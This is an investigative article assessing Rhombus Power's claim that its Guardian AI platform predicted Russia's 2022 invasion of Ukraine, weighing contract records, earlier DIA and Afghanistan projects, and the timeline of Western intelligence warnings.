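# Rhombus Power's Guardian and the claim that AI predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

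## What Guardian does and where it came from

Guardian is the artificial intelligence platform of Rhombus Power, a company in Mountain View, California. Frank Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported for the Associated Press that Rhombus had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. If that is true, a small firm using only public and commercially available data warned a US government client of Europe's largest war since 1945 in time to act; otherwise, officials may be trusting a number that nobody has checked. Citing records, reporters at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, wrote in *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026) that the company's pitch to the US military did not always match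 reality.

Intelligence services call this kind of work "indications and warning." They watch for signs of a coming attack and alert decision-makers in time to act. An indication is any observation that bears on what an adversary can or intends to do, such as a field hospital going up near a border. Strategic warning is notice of a developing major threat, given early enough to change policy. Much of this work has traditionally relied on spies, intercepted messages and military satellites. Guardian relies on open-source data, meaning information that is public or for sale, such as news, social media, commercial satellite images and business records.

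A warning system can be used to identify a place at risk, predict a particular attack, or predict when that attack will come. Identifying the place is by far the easiest. Researchers at Conflict Forecast, an academic project that uses six million news articles to predict war, told the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2023) that about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of the end of an earlier conflict in the same country. A list of recent war zones would therefore include most of the places where new conflicts begin. Wars in countries that had been at peace are rare and hard to predict, and timing is hard to predict everywhere.

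The same project also shows how hard it can be to judge whether a prediction succeeded. In April 2023 it detected a surge of military talk in Russian media, and one of its researchers later suggested that this might have signalled the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June. That may be right, but the surge did not show who would mutiny or when, and the researcher made the connection after the mutiny. The same problem applies to Ukraine. Fighting had gone on in the country's east since 2014, so people could tell without AI that it was at risk in 2021. Rhombus can be credited with predicting the invasion only if it said something about that particular attack.

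### From neutron detectors to Guardian

Rhombus worked on nuclear detection before it moved into forecasting. Its founder and chief executive, Anshu Roy, has a doctorate from the University of Michigan, where he studied materials, complex systems, high-performance computing and turbulence, according to Just Security's *Anshu Roy*. He left a research post at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2012 to start the company. That date comes from a company press release of spring 2014, Fierce Sensors' *Silicon Valley startup announces breakthrough nuclear detection technology*, but The Org's *Anshu Roy* puts the founding in 2011. The company's first product was Mercury, a neutron detector for finding smuggled nuclear material that didn't need helium-3, the scarce gas such detectors normally used.

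Rhombus said in the press release that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had verified Mercury against national standards. It also quoted the Nobel laureate Alan Heeger, who called the detector ten times more accurate than its rivals and free of false positives. Heeger was not a disinterested judge, since he had worked with Roy on a record-setting solar cell, according to The Org. Rhombus also offered Mercury to a University of Nebraska team that wanted to measure solar neutrons aboard the International Space Station, according to a company announcement that SpaceRef published as *Mercury headed to International Space Station*.

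It is less clear how Rhombus went from making particle detectors to forecasting wars. Craig Dudley, a division chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, recalled in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2021) that by spring 2019 the agency already had a relationship with a small Silicon Valley start-up, which had built "stability models" from historical data. Dudley didn't name the company, but Bajak later identified it as Rhombus.

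Most of the public description of Guardian comes from Roy. Bajak reported that the system draws on more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages, all open-source and gathered over ten years or more, including news, satellite images and data from cyberspace. Ten years before that article, Rhombus was announcing a neutron detector and did not mention news feeds, so part of the archive is probably older material that the company acquired later.

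Guardian also needs a baseline, a record of how much activity is normal at a given place. Roy has described this only by implication. He told The National that in late 2021 Guardian picked out strategic locations that were "glowing particularly hot in terms of activity and changes", which implies a comparison with their usual activity. The platform then searched all its data for anomalies at those locations. It identified the important individuals there and examined their purchases and daily habits, down to local business transactions where Russian forces had their bases. Roy told Bajak, "We can track people, we can track objects."

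The last step is interpretation. Roy said the results, "once interpreted in context", showed people doing what one does "when you're preparing for the long haul". He did not say who interprets them. Presumably an analyst does, since Stanley McChrystal, the retired US general who advises Rhombus, told the same newspaper that such software would multiply the power of human experts, not replace them.

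This last step matters a great deal. If shops near a garrison suddenly sell far more winter clothing, that is decent evidence that the troops are going to stay. But they would stay whether the army was about to invade or was there to frighten the neighbours into concessions. Getting from the purchases to the 80% therefore requires a judgment about intent, made by a person or by software.

Roy doesn't explain how that happens in these interviews, and neither does the reseller SoftwareOne in its product listing. SoftwareOne mentions "advanced machine learning models" and sources such as social media and embassy statements. It also advertises functions that have little to do with warning, such as tracking who drives a narrative online and writing counter-narratives. There is still no documentation of which models Guardian runs, what past cases they were trained on, or how an anomaly is converted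 into a probability.

The missing step matters because the 80% figure could have come from very different methods. It could be the output of a statistical model fitted to past invasions, the share of simulated futures in which Russia attacks, a language model's answer to a question, or an analyst's own estimate from the evidence. A fitted model would have had very few cases to learn from, since full-scale invasions of one large state by another are rare. An analyst's estimate might be sensible, but then much of the credit would belong to the analyst.

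### Sable Spear

The company's standing with intelligence officials owes much to Sable Spear, a DIA project on fentanyl, the synthetic opioid. Brian Drake, who led a team of DIA analysts, wanted to map an entire trafficking network in near real time. According to Dudley's account in the CIA journal, the team travelled to Palo Alto with two borrowed data scientists to translate between intelligence officers and engineers. The company had to expose the networks that distribute illicit fentanyl, use only open sources, and show its evidence so that analysts could check it. It delivered results four months later.

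Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019) quotes Drake explaining the method at a conference in August 2019. The system took in 43 million websites, eight million cargo receipts, a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources, and looked for inconsistencies between them. If a satellite image showed a vacant field at a company's business address, that was a strong sign of deception. Website code also revealed connections, because developers reuse their work. An unusual combination of tools on five supposedly separate sites could tie all five to one network. In a later phase, the project scored each trafficker on a "criminality index", which rose with the number of advertisements posted and the number of different crimes involved.

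Sources give different baselines for the reported results of 100% more companies, 400% more people and 900% more illicit activities. Bajak compared the totals for companies and people with human-only analysis, while Dudley compared all three with the DIA's own output. Drake, speaking at the time, described all three as increases since private contractors had joined about four months earlier. The agency's own write-up, *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* (Van Dam, 2019), dated the 900% increase from the start of the project, which by Drake's account was about eight months before the contractors arrived.

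These may all be loose descriptions of one comparison, in which "human-only" means the analysts' tally before the contractors came. Even so, it was not a controlled test, because the contractors brought new money and data as well as new software. The published accounts also give percentages without the underlying counts, so a 100% increase could mean 20 more companies or 2,000 more. Dudley, who accepted an agency award on the team's behalf and was plainly an enthusiast, conceded that some of the hits were false positives, which the analysts used to correct the software, but did not say how many. Drake boasted that the team was producing more targets than law enforcement could act on, but that does not show how many would have held up in court.

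Still, the project was real and its sponsors were impressed. Bajak also reported something earlier reports had missed, that Rhombus used generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. That fits with the "charge sheets" Dudley described in 2021.

Sable Spear found traffickers who were already trading; it did not forecast. Dudley made this clear using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts reasoning into three levels: noticing which things occur together, predicting what an intervention would change, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. The software succeeded at the first level. Dudley thought the same approach could one day monitor missile deployments or the planning of extremist groups.

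### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry comes much closer to indications and warning, because it made forecasts of future attacks. Thomas Spahr's *Raven Sentry* (2024) describes the project from the inside. Spahr, a US Army colonel, was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at NATO's headquarters in Kabul from July 2019 to July 2020. American troops were leaving Afghanistan, along with informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts. A small team set out to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres using only unclassified data.

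The analysts started from templates of how such attacks unfold, some based on patterns from the Soviet war of the 1980s. They used press reports to identify past attacks, then collected satellite images and social media posts from the weeks before each one, covering nearby mosques, meeting places and infiltration routes. They labelled much of this material by hand in spreadsheets, using map squares one kilometre across. After training the model on three databases of past attacks, the team used it to monitor 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news and other open material.

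Unusual movement along an old infiltration route, a political gathering that might be a target, or townspeople behaving as if they expected trouble all raised the estimated risk. The estimate also rose or fell with background conditions, since attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F, the moon was less than 30% illuminated and no rain was falling. The estimate usually crossed the threshold for a warning only when several anomalies occurred together. Analysts then wrote weekly reports that named a place and a window of time. In Spahr's example, the provincial centre at Jalalabad is at risk between July 1 and July 12, with a forecast of 41 deaths and a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 55.

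In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached about 70% accuracy. People repeat this figure, but Spahr never defines it. A made-up example shows why that is a problem. Suppose insurgents attack 10 of 100 towns, and the system issues warnings for 37 towns, including 7 of the 10 attacked. It has caught 70% of the attacks, but only 19% of its warnings were right. Counting the 60 quiet towns it correctly left alone, it was right about 67 of the 100 towns. A system that never issued a warning would have been right about 90.

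Spahr gives some reason to suspect that the first kind of figure makes the tool look better than it is. The team accepted more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, as in cancer screening, and treated the tool's output as raw reporting to check against other intelligence. In testing, it responded to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, in most cases meeting the goal of over 48 hours' notice. That is encouraging, but Spahr does not report how often it raised an alarm and no attack followed.

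*The Economist* covered the story in July 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*, Spahr told the magazine that 70% was similar to what human analysts achieved, only much faster. The comparison gives the figure some context but doesn't define what it measures. A source in British Defence Intelligence also told the magazine that having such algorithms before the invasion of Ukraine would have made things much easier. That remark is odd if Rhombus built Raven Sentry and was running something similar on Russia in 2021. It doesn't refute the company's claim, though, since a British official may not have known what an American client was buying.

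The claim that Rhombus built Raven Sentry comes from the company's side, and Spahr's article does not confirm it. Spahr mentions only an "industry partner", a team of Silicon Valley engineers whom the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped to contract. Gradient Consulting, which lists Rhombus as a client and helps it sell to US allies, names the company in a notice titled *The Economist*. The notice links to the magazine's article and describes Raven Sentry as work that Rhombus "was privileged to drive". The attribution is still plausible. Rhombus's location fits Spahr's description, and Spahr recalls that members of the US intelligence community approached the Kabul headquarters about AI warning models around the autumn of 2019, just after Sable Spear had become well known.

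Even if that is true, Raven Sentry's task was different from predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Raven Sentry had 18 years of archived open-source material, many similar attacks on known towns to learn from, and analysts with several tours of experience who could correct it each time an attack did or didn't happen. There was no comparable series of events from which to learn to predict the invasion. Raven Sentry also warned of attacks only days or perhaps two weeks ahead, rather than four months.

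## Contracts and military users, 2020 to 2026

The largest sum on public record for Guardian came from the US Air Force's budget planners. On September 28, 2020, the Air Force's office for strategic plans and programs signed a five-year agreement called "Rhombus Guardian". It allowed the Air Force to pay Rhombus up to $200 million, of which about $146 million has been committed, according to *FA87262090007*, a Federal Compass database page named after the agreement's number. Federal Compass sells market research to contractors, so the figure is second-hand and the government's own spending record might differ.

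Even so, this is a lot of money for a small AI company. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that funds prototypes from commercial technology companies, obligated $113.9 million for all its AI prototypes between June 2016 and September 2022, spread over 41 awards, according to its *Annual Report FY 2022*. It matters what the Air Force was buying, because if it had paid Rhombus more than that for warnings of war, this would be a strong sign that a well-informed customer valued them.

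### Ceilings and obligations

The Air Force used an other transaction agreement, a kind of defence contract that falls outside the usual procurement rules. The Pentagon often uses these agreements to get prototypes from companies that don't normally work for it. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report 2020*, companies send that office a five-page proposal or a 15-slide deck. The unit invites a short list to pitch, chooses one or more, and pays them to build and test a prototype, which takes 13 months on average.

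If the prototype works, the military can award a much larger production agreement without another competition, according to a Defense Innovation Unit notice to applicants. In 364 days, Kinetica, a database company, went from a $2 million prototype for tracking aircraft over North America to a production agreement worth up to $100 million. Federal Compass doesn't report whether the Air Force was paying Rhombus for a prototype or for production, or how many rival offers the Air Force received, so it is hard to tell how demanding a test Rhombus had to pass.

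The agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the most it may pay. The government has obligated, or committed, $146 million of that, which is 73%. The Air Force never owed Rhombus the other $54 million.

A small company can fail if the government commits less money than a contract might bring. Kirchhoff and Shah, two former leaders of DIU, acknowledge in *Ukraine and the Battlefield of the Future* that Capella Space, which runs radar satellites, almost went bankrupt after the unit failed to deliver the full $50 million in Pentagon funds it had promised.

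The ceiling on another Rhombus contract is a poor guide to the contract's value to the company. In November 2020 Rhombus won a place on the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to link forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The contract has a ceiling of $950 million, shared by about two dozen companies in that month's announcement alone, including Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A place gave each company only the right to compete for orders. With 98% of the ordering period gone, the Air Force had obligated $3,800 to Rhombus, according to HigherGov's *FA861221D0083*, a page in another commercial database. That may be only the small minimum that such contracts usually guarantee.

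Contract ceilings can also make a government office's results look bigger than they are. DIU reported that the 17 projects it moved from prototype into wider use in fiscal 2022 had combined contract ceilings of $1.3 billion. One contract, for the satellite image analysis company Orbital Insight, accounts for $950 million of that. That matches the ceiling of the battle management contract, which suggests that Orbital Insight may simply have joined the same large pool of vendors.

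### What the Air Force bought

The office that signed the 2020 agreement prepares the Air Force's budget and its five-year spending plan. Its head in 2024, Lieutenant General Richard Moore, described the work in AFA's *A Fireside Chat with Lt. Gen. Richard Moore* (2024), an interview with the editor of the Air & Space Forces Association's magazine. Congress had capped the 2025 budget, so the planners cut six F-35 and six F-15EX fighters from their planned purchases. This saved roughly $600 million on each type, plus the cost of maintaining and flying the planes. They used the savings to keep maintenance, flying hours and bases funded at about the same share of their needs as the year before.

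The Air Force wanted Guardian to trace the knock-on effects of investment decisions. Joe McDade, Moore's deputy, explained the plan in Federal News Network's *New decision advantage tool will change how Air Force makes investment decisions* (2023). Leaders were still making these decisions from spreadsheets and slides. If they were considering another F-35, Guardian would show how much it would cost to sustain, when those costs would arrive, and how many flying hours and people it would need.

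The Air Force and Rhombus first built general models of how the service works, such as how it maintains its weapons. They could then adapt these "meta-models", which McDade said had taken three years, to particular aircraft. The first version of the tool was due in January 2024, and McDade expected it to have bugs.

McDade did not mention a contract number, but the office, the product's name and the three years of work all match the 2020 agreement, so that agreement very probably paid for this tool. It may also have paid for other things, since Federal Compass doesn't break the spending down by task.

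Budgeting is a very different problem from warning. It means predicting what an intervention would change, the second of the three levels in Dudley's scheme. The Air Force controls the intervention and has its own records of costs, staff and flying hours. An analyst watching Russia has to infer a foreign government's intentions from outside, using data that the government may be trying to distort. Software that is useless for warning could still be good at budgeting, so the $146 million is no evidence that Guardian warns well of war. It does suggest that Rhombus could keep a large customer for years.

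It isn't clear how well the budgeting tool worked either. McDade was its sponsor and spoke before its launch. In April 2024, three months after the first version was due, Moore said the main maintenance account would cover only a little over 70% of its needs by the end of the five-year plan. That was lower than during sequestration, the automatic budget cuts of 2013. Moore also said the Air Force had no data to show how badly aircraft availability would suffer, although McDade had said the tool would help leaders foresee availability, among other things.

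This may not be a failure of Guardian, because when funding falls to a record low, past budgets contain no comparable examples for a model to be built on.

### The Defense Innovation Unit

The link between Rhombus and DIU is Raven Sentry, the Afghan warning project. DIU helped to contract engineers for it. If they were from Rhombus, as Gradient says, DIU helped bring the company in between the autumn of 2019, when talks began, and October 2020, when the system was already running. DIU may not have paid for the work, since it also arranges contracts that other parts of the military fund. Neither a DIU payment to Rhombus nor its amount has been confirmed.

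The unit's annual reports do not supply the missing information. Its 2020 report lists two AI products that moved from prototype into wider use, one from Kinetica and one from Tamr, whose software helps the Air Force judge which equipment an aircraft can safely carry. Rhombus is not among the vendors of the 17 projects that moved into wider use in fiscal 2022.

This is weak evidence against a link, because the military never adopts most prototypes. DIU awarded 56 prototype agreements in 2020 alone, and by its own count only about 43% of its projects had produced anything the military adopted. Raven Sentry would have been an unlikely candidate for adoption anyway, because it served a headquarters in Kabul and American forces left Afghanistan in August 2021.

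One of the 17 projects, "Peacetime Indications and Warning", was separate from Guardian, though its name sounds like a description of it. Its vendors were Capella and Orbital Insight, with prototype awards of $10.6 million and $10.1 million. The project paid for images from small commercial satellites and for software to analyse them. Capella's satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and can pick out objects less than 20 inches across.

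Kirchhoff and Shah credit Capella with helping to expose Russia's preparations. When Putin denied that an invasion was coming, the Pentagon gave CNN one of Capella's images. Showing that troops are massing is different from predicting months ahead that they will attack, but DIU's known contribution to warning about Ukraine came from satellites, through companies other than Rhombus.

### European Command

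The Air Force's statements and the contract records do not confirm that US European Command (EUCOM) used Guardian. EUCOM is responsible for American military operations in Europe, so it would have been a natural user of a tool that could foresee an attack on Ukraine. However, both databases show the Air Force as the buyer, and McDade spoke only of putting the tool on desktops across the Air Force.

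EUCOM could still have used Guardian or seen its forecasts without signing a contract for it. According to DIU's 2020 report, more than one defence organisation can use the same production agreement, so a command might get software through a contract that another office had signed. A free trial or a briefing might leave no contract record. Officers at EUCOM could also have read a shared forecast made with Guardian without ever having the software.

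There is better evidence that Rhombus tried to sell to military headquarters. POGO reported that retired generals and defence officials helped sell the company's AI tools to the US military. In *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026), Federal News Network asked whether the company had misled those commands about its ability to predict world events.

But a command may hear a pitch without buying the product, or buy it and hardly use it. A sale is also weaker evidence that the software works when the company has well-connected advisers, because an officer may take a meeting at the request of a respected former general.

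### Customers and products by 2026

The Air Force agreement was due to end on September 27, 2025. Simplify's *Rhombus Power*, a company profile on a job-search site, mentions an Air Force contract dated one day earlier and worth up to $200 million. This looks like a renewal of the old agreement, which had the same ceiling.

If the profile is right, the new contract is an indefinite-delivery contract, like the battle management one, and the Air Force orders work under it as needed. The $200 million would again be a ceiling, and Simplify's profile does not include how much the Air Force has obligated. The renewal is plausible but not established, because a job site is a poor source for defence contracts.

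The same profile mentions a multi-year deal in the Philippines but doesn't give the customer or the price. The only date it gives is October 2026, when someone cited the deal. Without a named customer, we can't tell whether the deal was for early warning, budgeting software or something else. A Philippine deal would fit with Gradient's work selling Rhombus products to US allies, and the Philippines has a clear use for early warning because of its tense maritime dispute with China.

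By 2026 Rhombus Power was selling two products, Guardian and Ambient AI. Its job advertisement for a *Strategic Solutions Associate* describes both as sources of real-time "predictive intelligence" for defence and national security organisations worldwide. The advertisement presents the two together, so it is unclear what Ambient AI does that Guardian doesn't. Another Rhombus advertisement, on the job site Hirebase, repeats this description and adds what seems to be an older one, in which the company works on data and sensing problems in security, energy and healthcare.

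Rhombus has also spent money to raise its profile in Washington by sponsoring the AI+ Expo, as lead sponsor in 2025 and again as a sponsor in May 2026. The event is run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in AI. SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, said in the SCSP (2026) announcement that the company "embodies the spirit of American innovation", though such praise is routine for a sponsor.

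According to an announcement (SCSP, 2025), Rhombus Power's platforms combine data and modelling with "human expertise". This is another reason to suspect that people contributed to the 80% forecast for Ukraine.

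## The forecast of Russia's invasion, autumn 2021 to February 2022

No public version of Guardian's forecast from before the invasion of February 24, 2022, is known. The known accounts date from 2023 and later, and the fullest come from Rhombus's chief executive and its best-known adviser. The unnamed client may hold a dated report that would settle whether Guardian predicted the invasion. Without that report, the best available test is to compare the exact wording of the claim with what governments already knew in October 2021.

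### How the claim became public

In June 2022, as NATO leaders met in Madrid, Roy and others with ties to Rhombus wrote about the lessons of the war in Just Security's *NATO Must Tackle Digital Authoritarianism* (2022). They argued that developing AI with allies would give the West an edge in areas including "predictive warning of crises", but did not say that Rhombus had predicted the war. This is weak evidence against the claim, since the client may have insisted on secrecy and the article was about policy, not products.

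The claim surfaced in 2023, when McChrystal and Roy wrote an essay for an issue of the magazine *Foreign Policy* on AI. The editors' introduction describes systems, already in use, that predict battlefield outcomes from huge amounts of data, but it doesn't mention Ukraine. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, McChrystal wrote in the essay that Rhombus had predicted the invasion better than the US national security apparatus. "Better" might mean earlier, more confidently or more exactly, and how impressive the claim is depends heavily on which is meant.

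On July 21, 2023, The National published Roy's account of the busy locations, the key individuals and the purchases that suggested a long stay. Roy said the analysis had helped his team assess Russia's intentions in late 2021 and warn of an invasion months before it happened. He did not give the warning's probability or date, or name the client who received it. McChrystal spoke to the newspaper only in general terms about the value of "high probability or high confidence indicators".

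The 80% figure appeared ten months later, when Bajak reported it for the Associated Press on May 23, 2024. Bajak added that the forecast was for a different US government client from the one behind Sable Spear. That seems to rule out the DIA, but leaves European Command and many other offices as possibilities. The AP also included the claim in its captions to photographs of Roy and McChrystal at the AI Expo in Washington on May 7, which the Bulgarian news agency BTA republished as *Intelligence Embracing AI*.

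Bajak stated the forecast as fact. His next sentence begins "Rhombus says" and reports that the company "also" alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. The "also" suggests that Rhombus was his source for both statements. He may have had confirmation from an official who wouldn't go on the record, but he didn't mention any.

Later writers have been more careful. SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025) refers to "reports" that commercial AI predicted events leading up to the invasion. This is a weaker claim than predicting the invasion itself, because the massing of troops was also an event leading up to it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, wrote that Rhombus had "reportedly" tested such a system on anticipating military aggression. They cited McChrystal and Roy's essay for this, so their paper adds no new evidence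 for the claim.

### Generative AI or anomaly detection

The Associated Press credited the forecast to generative AI, which Bajak defined as models trained on vast datasets to produce text, images, video and human-like conversation on demand. Roy's account from the year before describes anomaly detection, which doesn't require generative AI. Anomaly detection could be as simple as a rule that sends an alert when truck traffic at a depot rises far above its normal range for the season.

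Both descriptions could be true. Guardian might have found the anomalies with one set of models and used a language model to summarise them, as Rhombus used generative AI to write evidence summaries for Sable Spear. In that case, the Associated Press credited the forecast to the part of the system that wrote it up. Rhombus might instead have used a generative model to produce many possible futures and counted how many included an invasion, but nothing Roy has said publicly about Ukraine suggests this.

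The first explanation seems likelier because it fits both Roy's account and the company's earlier work. Roy also told Bajak that the ability to predict what adversaries will do was "probably going to be" one of the biggest shifts in national security. The future tense is slightly odd if his company had already done this with generative AI in 2021, though he may have been thinking of the ability's spread across government. By May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the "generative AI" label also had obvious commercial appeal.

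The difference matters to buyers because, if anomaly detection and human judgment produced the 2021 forecast, its success is weak evidence of how well a language model would predict the next war.

### What a checkable forecast would contain

Only some of the information needed to check Guardian's forecast is public. An outsider would need to know exactly what Rhombus predicted, by when, and with what probability, and would need proof of when the forecast went out, who received it, and how it changed afterwards.

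| Detail | What is public |
|---|---|
| Exact event | "Full-scale invasion", in Bajak's words; Rhombus has not released the original wording |
| Probability | 80% |
| Deadline | Nothing |
| Date issued | "Four months in advance", so about October 24, 2021; no dated document |
| Recipient | An unnamed US government client |
| Later revisions | Nothing |

The missing deadline is the most serious gap. "Four months in advance" is the time between the forecast and the start of the war, which was known only afterwards. It does not show that Guardian predicted an invasion within four months.

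Suppose the 80% referred to an invasion at any time in the next year, with the same risk every month. The chance of no invasion would be 20% over the full year and the cube root of 0.2, or about 58%, over four months. That leaves a 42% chance of invasion by late February. If the 80% covered five years instead, the chance of invasion in the first four months would be only about 10%. An 80% chance of invasion by the end of February 2022 would have been a far bolder forecast than either.

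The report's exact description of the event also matters. In the spring of 2021, American officials had thought that Russia might annex the Donbas, Ukraine's contested eastern region, or at most seize a land corridor to Crimea. If Guardian's report predicted "major military action against Ukraine", either of those would have made the prediction correct. Bajak's "full-scale invasion" could be the report's own wording or someone's summary written after the invasion.

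Public forecasts about the same war show what is missing. *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), a blog post from the first days of the invasion, collected forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for precisely worded questions. One question was whether Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April 1, 2022. The forecast reached 90% on the first day. It later fell suddenly from 78% to 72%, after a defiant speech by Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky and a report that Ukrainians had driven back Russian paratroopers. It was 69% when the post came out.

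Kyiv didn't fall, so these forecasters were wrong to think it probably would, but anyone can see how far off they were and when they changed their forecasts. Readers could also check whether the forecasts were consistent with each other. The blogger noticed that a question about Russia taking three of six big cities stood at 71%, almost the same as the Kyiv question, even though it allowed two more months. Guardian correctly rated the invasion as likely, but outsiders can't examine its forecast in this way. They don't know whether the 80% rose, fell or stayed the same between October and February.

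### What governments knew in October 2021

*The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026) gives the best dated account of the Western warnings. It reprints an investigation by the newspaper The Guardian that draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022), by five intelligence scholars at Brunel University London, is useful for troop numbers and official assessments. Together they make it possible to place the forecast from Rhombus's Guardian among the other warnings.

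| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Russia masses troops near Ukraine, as many as 80,000 according to Ukrainian sources, then announces the end of its exercises on April 22 | Abdalla and colleagues; Taipei Times |
| September 2021 | A second build-up begins | Taipei Times |
| By October 2021 | The build-up is hard to ignore, and new US intelligence suggests that Putin may want Kyiv | Taipei Times |
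| About October 24 | Guardian gives an invasion 80% certainty | Bajak |
| End of October | The CIA and Britain's MI6 send memos to Kyiv with their new assessments | Taipei Times |
| Early November | CIA director William Burns visits Moscow and comes back believing that Putin will invade | Taipei Times |
| Mid-November | Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, warns NATO intelligence chiefs in Brussels | Taipei Times |
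| December | Leaked US briefings put 70,000 Russian troops in place and up to 175,000 possible, with an offensive feasible in early 2022 | Abdalla and colleagues |
| Early January 2022 | The US learns of plans to attack through Belarus, land at Hostomel airport near Kyiv and assassinate Zelensky | Taipei Times |
| Under a week before the invasion | President Biden says he is "convinced" that Russia will attack within days | Abdalla and colleagues |

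The April build-up would be a good test of Guardian. American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on April 21 to make the case for military action, which alarmed Biden enough that he called Putin. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced that the exercises were over.

Rhombus has not published Guardian's estimate for April, when a system that looks for unusual military activity should have found plenty of it. If Guardian also gave a high probability of invasion that month, the October forecast was at least its second alarm of the year. If the probability stayed low in April and rose to 80% in October, Guardian had distinguished a threatening exercise from preparations for war, which would be much more impressive.

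By late October, the second build-up was weeks old, part of it was visible in commercial satellite images, and American analysts were already worried about an attack on Kyiv. The CIA and MI6 memos went out within about a week of Guardian's forecast, and "four months" is a round number that could easily be off by a week or two. On these dates, Guardian was not clearly ahead of US intelligence and may have been behind.

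McChrystal's "better" could still be accurate if it refers to confidence. Many in the American political elite were highly sceptical in October, so giving them a figure of 80% would have been bold. Even in December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Putin "had not yet made a decision".

Sullivan could still have thought an invasion likely, since a person can believe that a leader will probably do something the leader has not yet decided to do. Burns had already said yes in November when Biden asked whether Putin would invade. The CIA never established when Putin made up his mind, though some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020. US intelligence has published no probability for October that could be compared with the 80%.

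Guardian's forecast looks much better against those of the French, German, Polish and Ukrainian intelligence services, which mostly expected a bluff or a limited attack in the Donbas. It would also have been ahead of many outside experts. That would be an achievement for a small company using only open sources, though a lesser one than outdoing the CIA.

### What Guardian could have added

Guardian could have been valuable without being the first to warn of an invasion, because an office with no access to the most secret intelligence might have learned of the danger from Rhombus before hearing from the CIA. For the US government as a whole, though, an early warning would have had to come before the September build-up.

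Guardian could also have given officials independent confirmation, depending on how much of its evidence they had already seen. Suppose an official thinks an invasion is 60% likely because of the troops at the border. If Guardian then detects purchases that are three times as likely before an invasion as before a bluff, the odds rise from 60 to 40 to 180 to 40, or about 82%. But if Guardian's 80% comes mostly from satellite images of the same troops, the official should barely change the estimate.

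Guardian could plausibly have found something new. One US official recalled that most people in Russia didn't know about the plan, but that "enough things had to happen that it was very difficult to hide." Soldiers and suppliers can leave traces of a planned war without knowing about it. But Putin kept the invasion secret from all but a few officials until about two weeks before the attack, so the habits of most officers could show that they were preparing for something, but not what it was.

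Abdalla and colleagues explain that capabilities are fairly easy to detect, while intent is not. To judge intent, an analyst has to find actions that the adversary would take only if it meant to attack. The paper mentions that American officials worried about the distribution of medical supplies and that Russia was deploying the support units an invasion would need. Purchases for a long stay are weaker evidence, since they would also fit a bluff.

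Close observation misled some governments. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Poland's foreign intelligence agency, said that many of the Russian troops in Belarus were new recruits short of ammunition, fuel and training. The Poles took this force for a distraction from a limited attack in the Donbas. Ukrainian advisers were waiting for tactical preparations that they considered essential to any successful invasion, but Russia invaded without making them. Even a system that tracked fuel, ammunition and unit movements perfectly could have led to the same mistakes.

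One clear advantage of open sources is that governments can share them. The US and Britain hid the origin of their most sensitive intelligence to protect their sources, and many Europeans remembered the false case for invading Iraq in 2003. A European foreign minister told reporters that the Americans had warned them but had said, "You have to take our word for it." With commercial images and business records, allies could have checked the evidence themselves.

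The foreword to Jones's *Out of the Shadows* (2026) calls the Biden administration's willingness to disclose Russian plans one of the most critical parts of its support for Ukraine. According to Kirchhoff and Shah's article for CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, Putin released video of tanks on railway wagons, supposedly on their way home. Biden then said Putin was lying, citing as proof the Capella satellite image that the Pentagon had given CNN. There is no comparable public example of an official using evidence from Guardian.

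More shareable evidence probably would not have won over the main sceptics. Étienne de Poncins, then France's ambassador to Ukraine, said the French had the same information about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". Many European intelligence services thought the Russian force was far too small to hold a country that would resist, and that Putin was rational enough to see this. The plan was bad, as they thought, but he tried it anyway. Guardian's anomalies would not have addressed that objection, and to accept its 80% estimate, the allies would have had to trust Rhombus instead of the CIA.

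There is no public evidence that Guardian changed a decision. Biden sent Burns to Moscow after US intelligence agencies picked up signs of an invasion, and ordered his officials to start planning after Burns returned. People who saw the key intelligence told the reporters that much of it could have come from satellite images and from communications intercepted by the American and British signals agencies.

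An unexplained percentage probably wouldn't have influenced Biden much. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of the CIA for analysis, told Bajak that no president would accept a warning whose only explanation was that "the black box just told me so." Guardian's findings could still have reached Biden's advisers in an analyst's report that didn't mention where they came from, and the client would be in the best position to know whether they did.

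## How outsiders have judged the claim, 2023 to 2026

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) mentions the Ukraine forecast and calls Rhombus's predictions "reportedly accurate", citing Bajak's article for the Associated Press. SCSP, the non-profit behind the AI+ Expo, published the study in April 2025 with a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The study offers no evidence of its own, so it does not independently confirm that the predictions were accurate.

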